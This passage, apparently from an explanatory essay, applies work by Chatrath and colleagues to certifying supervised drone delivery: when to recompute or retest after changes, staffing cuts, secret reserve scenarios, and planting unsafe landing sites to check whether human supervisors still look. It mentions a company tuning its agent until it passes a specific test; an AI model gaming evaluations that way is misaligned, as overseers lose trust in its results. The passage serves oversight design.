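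Chatrath and colleagues offer a useful rule for how much work to repeat after a change. If only an assumption changes, such as the reviewers' accuracy, the company can recalculate the result from its existing records. If the definition of success changes, it can rescore the old records, as long as they contain the necessary information. If the agent, its tools or the kind of cases change, it has to run the tests again. A new software version for the drones would usually require new tests.

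The certificate should treat a temporary staff shortage differently from a permanent cut. If the second supervisor is ill, the company has no time to run tests, so the certificate could set a smaller fleet, such as three drones, that the company has already tested with one supervisor. If the operations director wants to abolish the second post, she has to show that one supervisor can handle the busiest moments alone.

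Retesting also needs scenarios that the company has not seen. A company that fails a test can adjust its software and training until the team passes that particular test. Chatrath and colleagues require a new set of cases whenever someone changes the review rule after seeing the results. A drone certifier would need to keep a secret reserve of emergency scenarios and replace those it has used.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. A clinic may put up a crane beside a route, or supervisors may start approving landings in five seconds instead of 20. Faster approvals shorten waits, so a monthly report of waiting times alone would show an improvement. The safety manager should check whether the supervisors have become more skilled or stopped looking at the pictures. Planting a few unsafe landing sites among the requests would help her find out.
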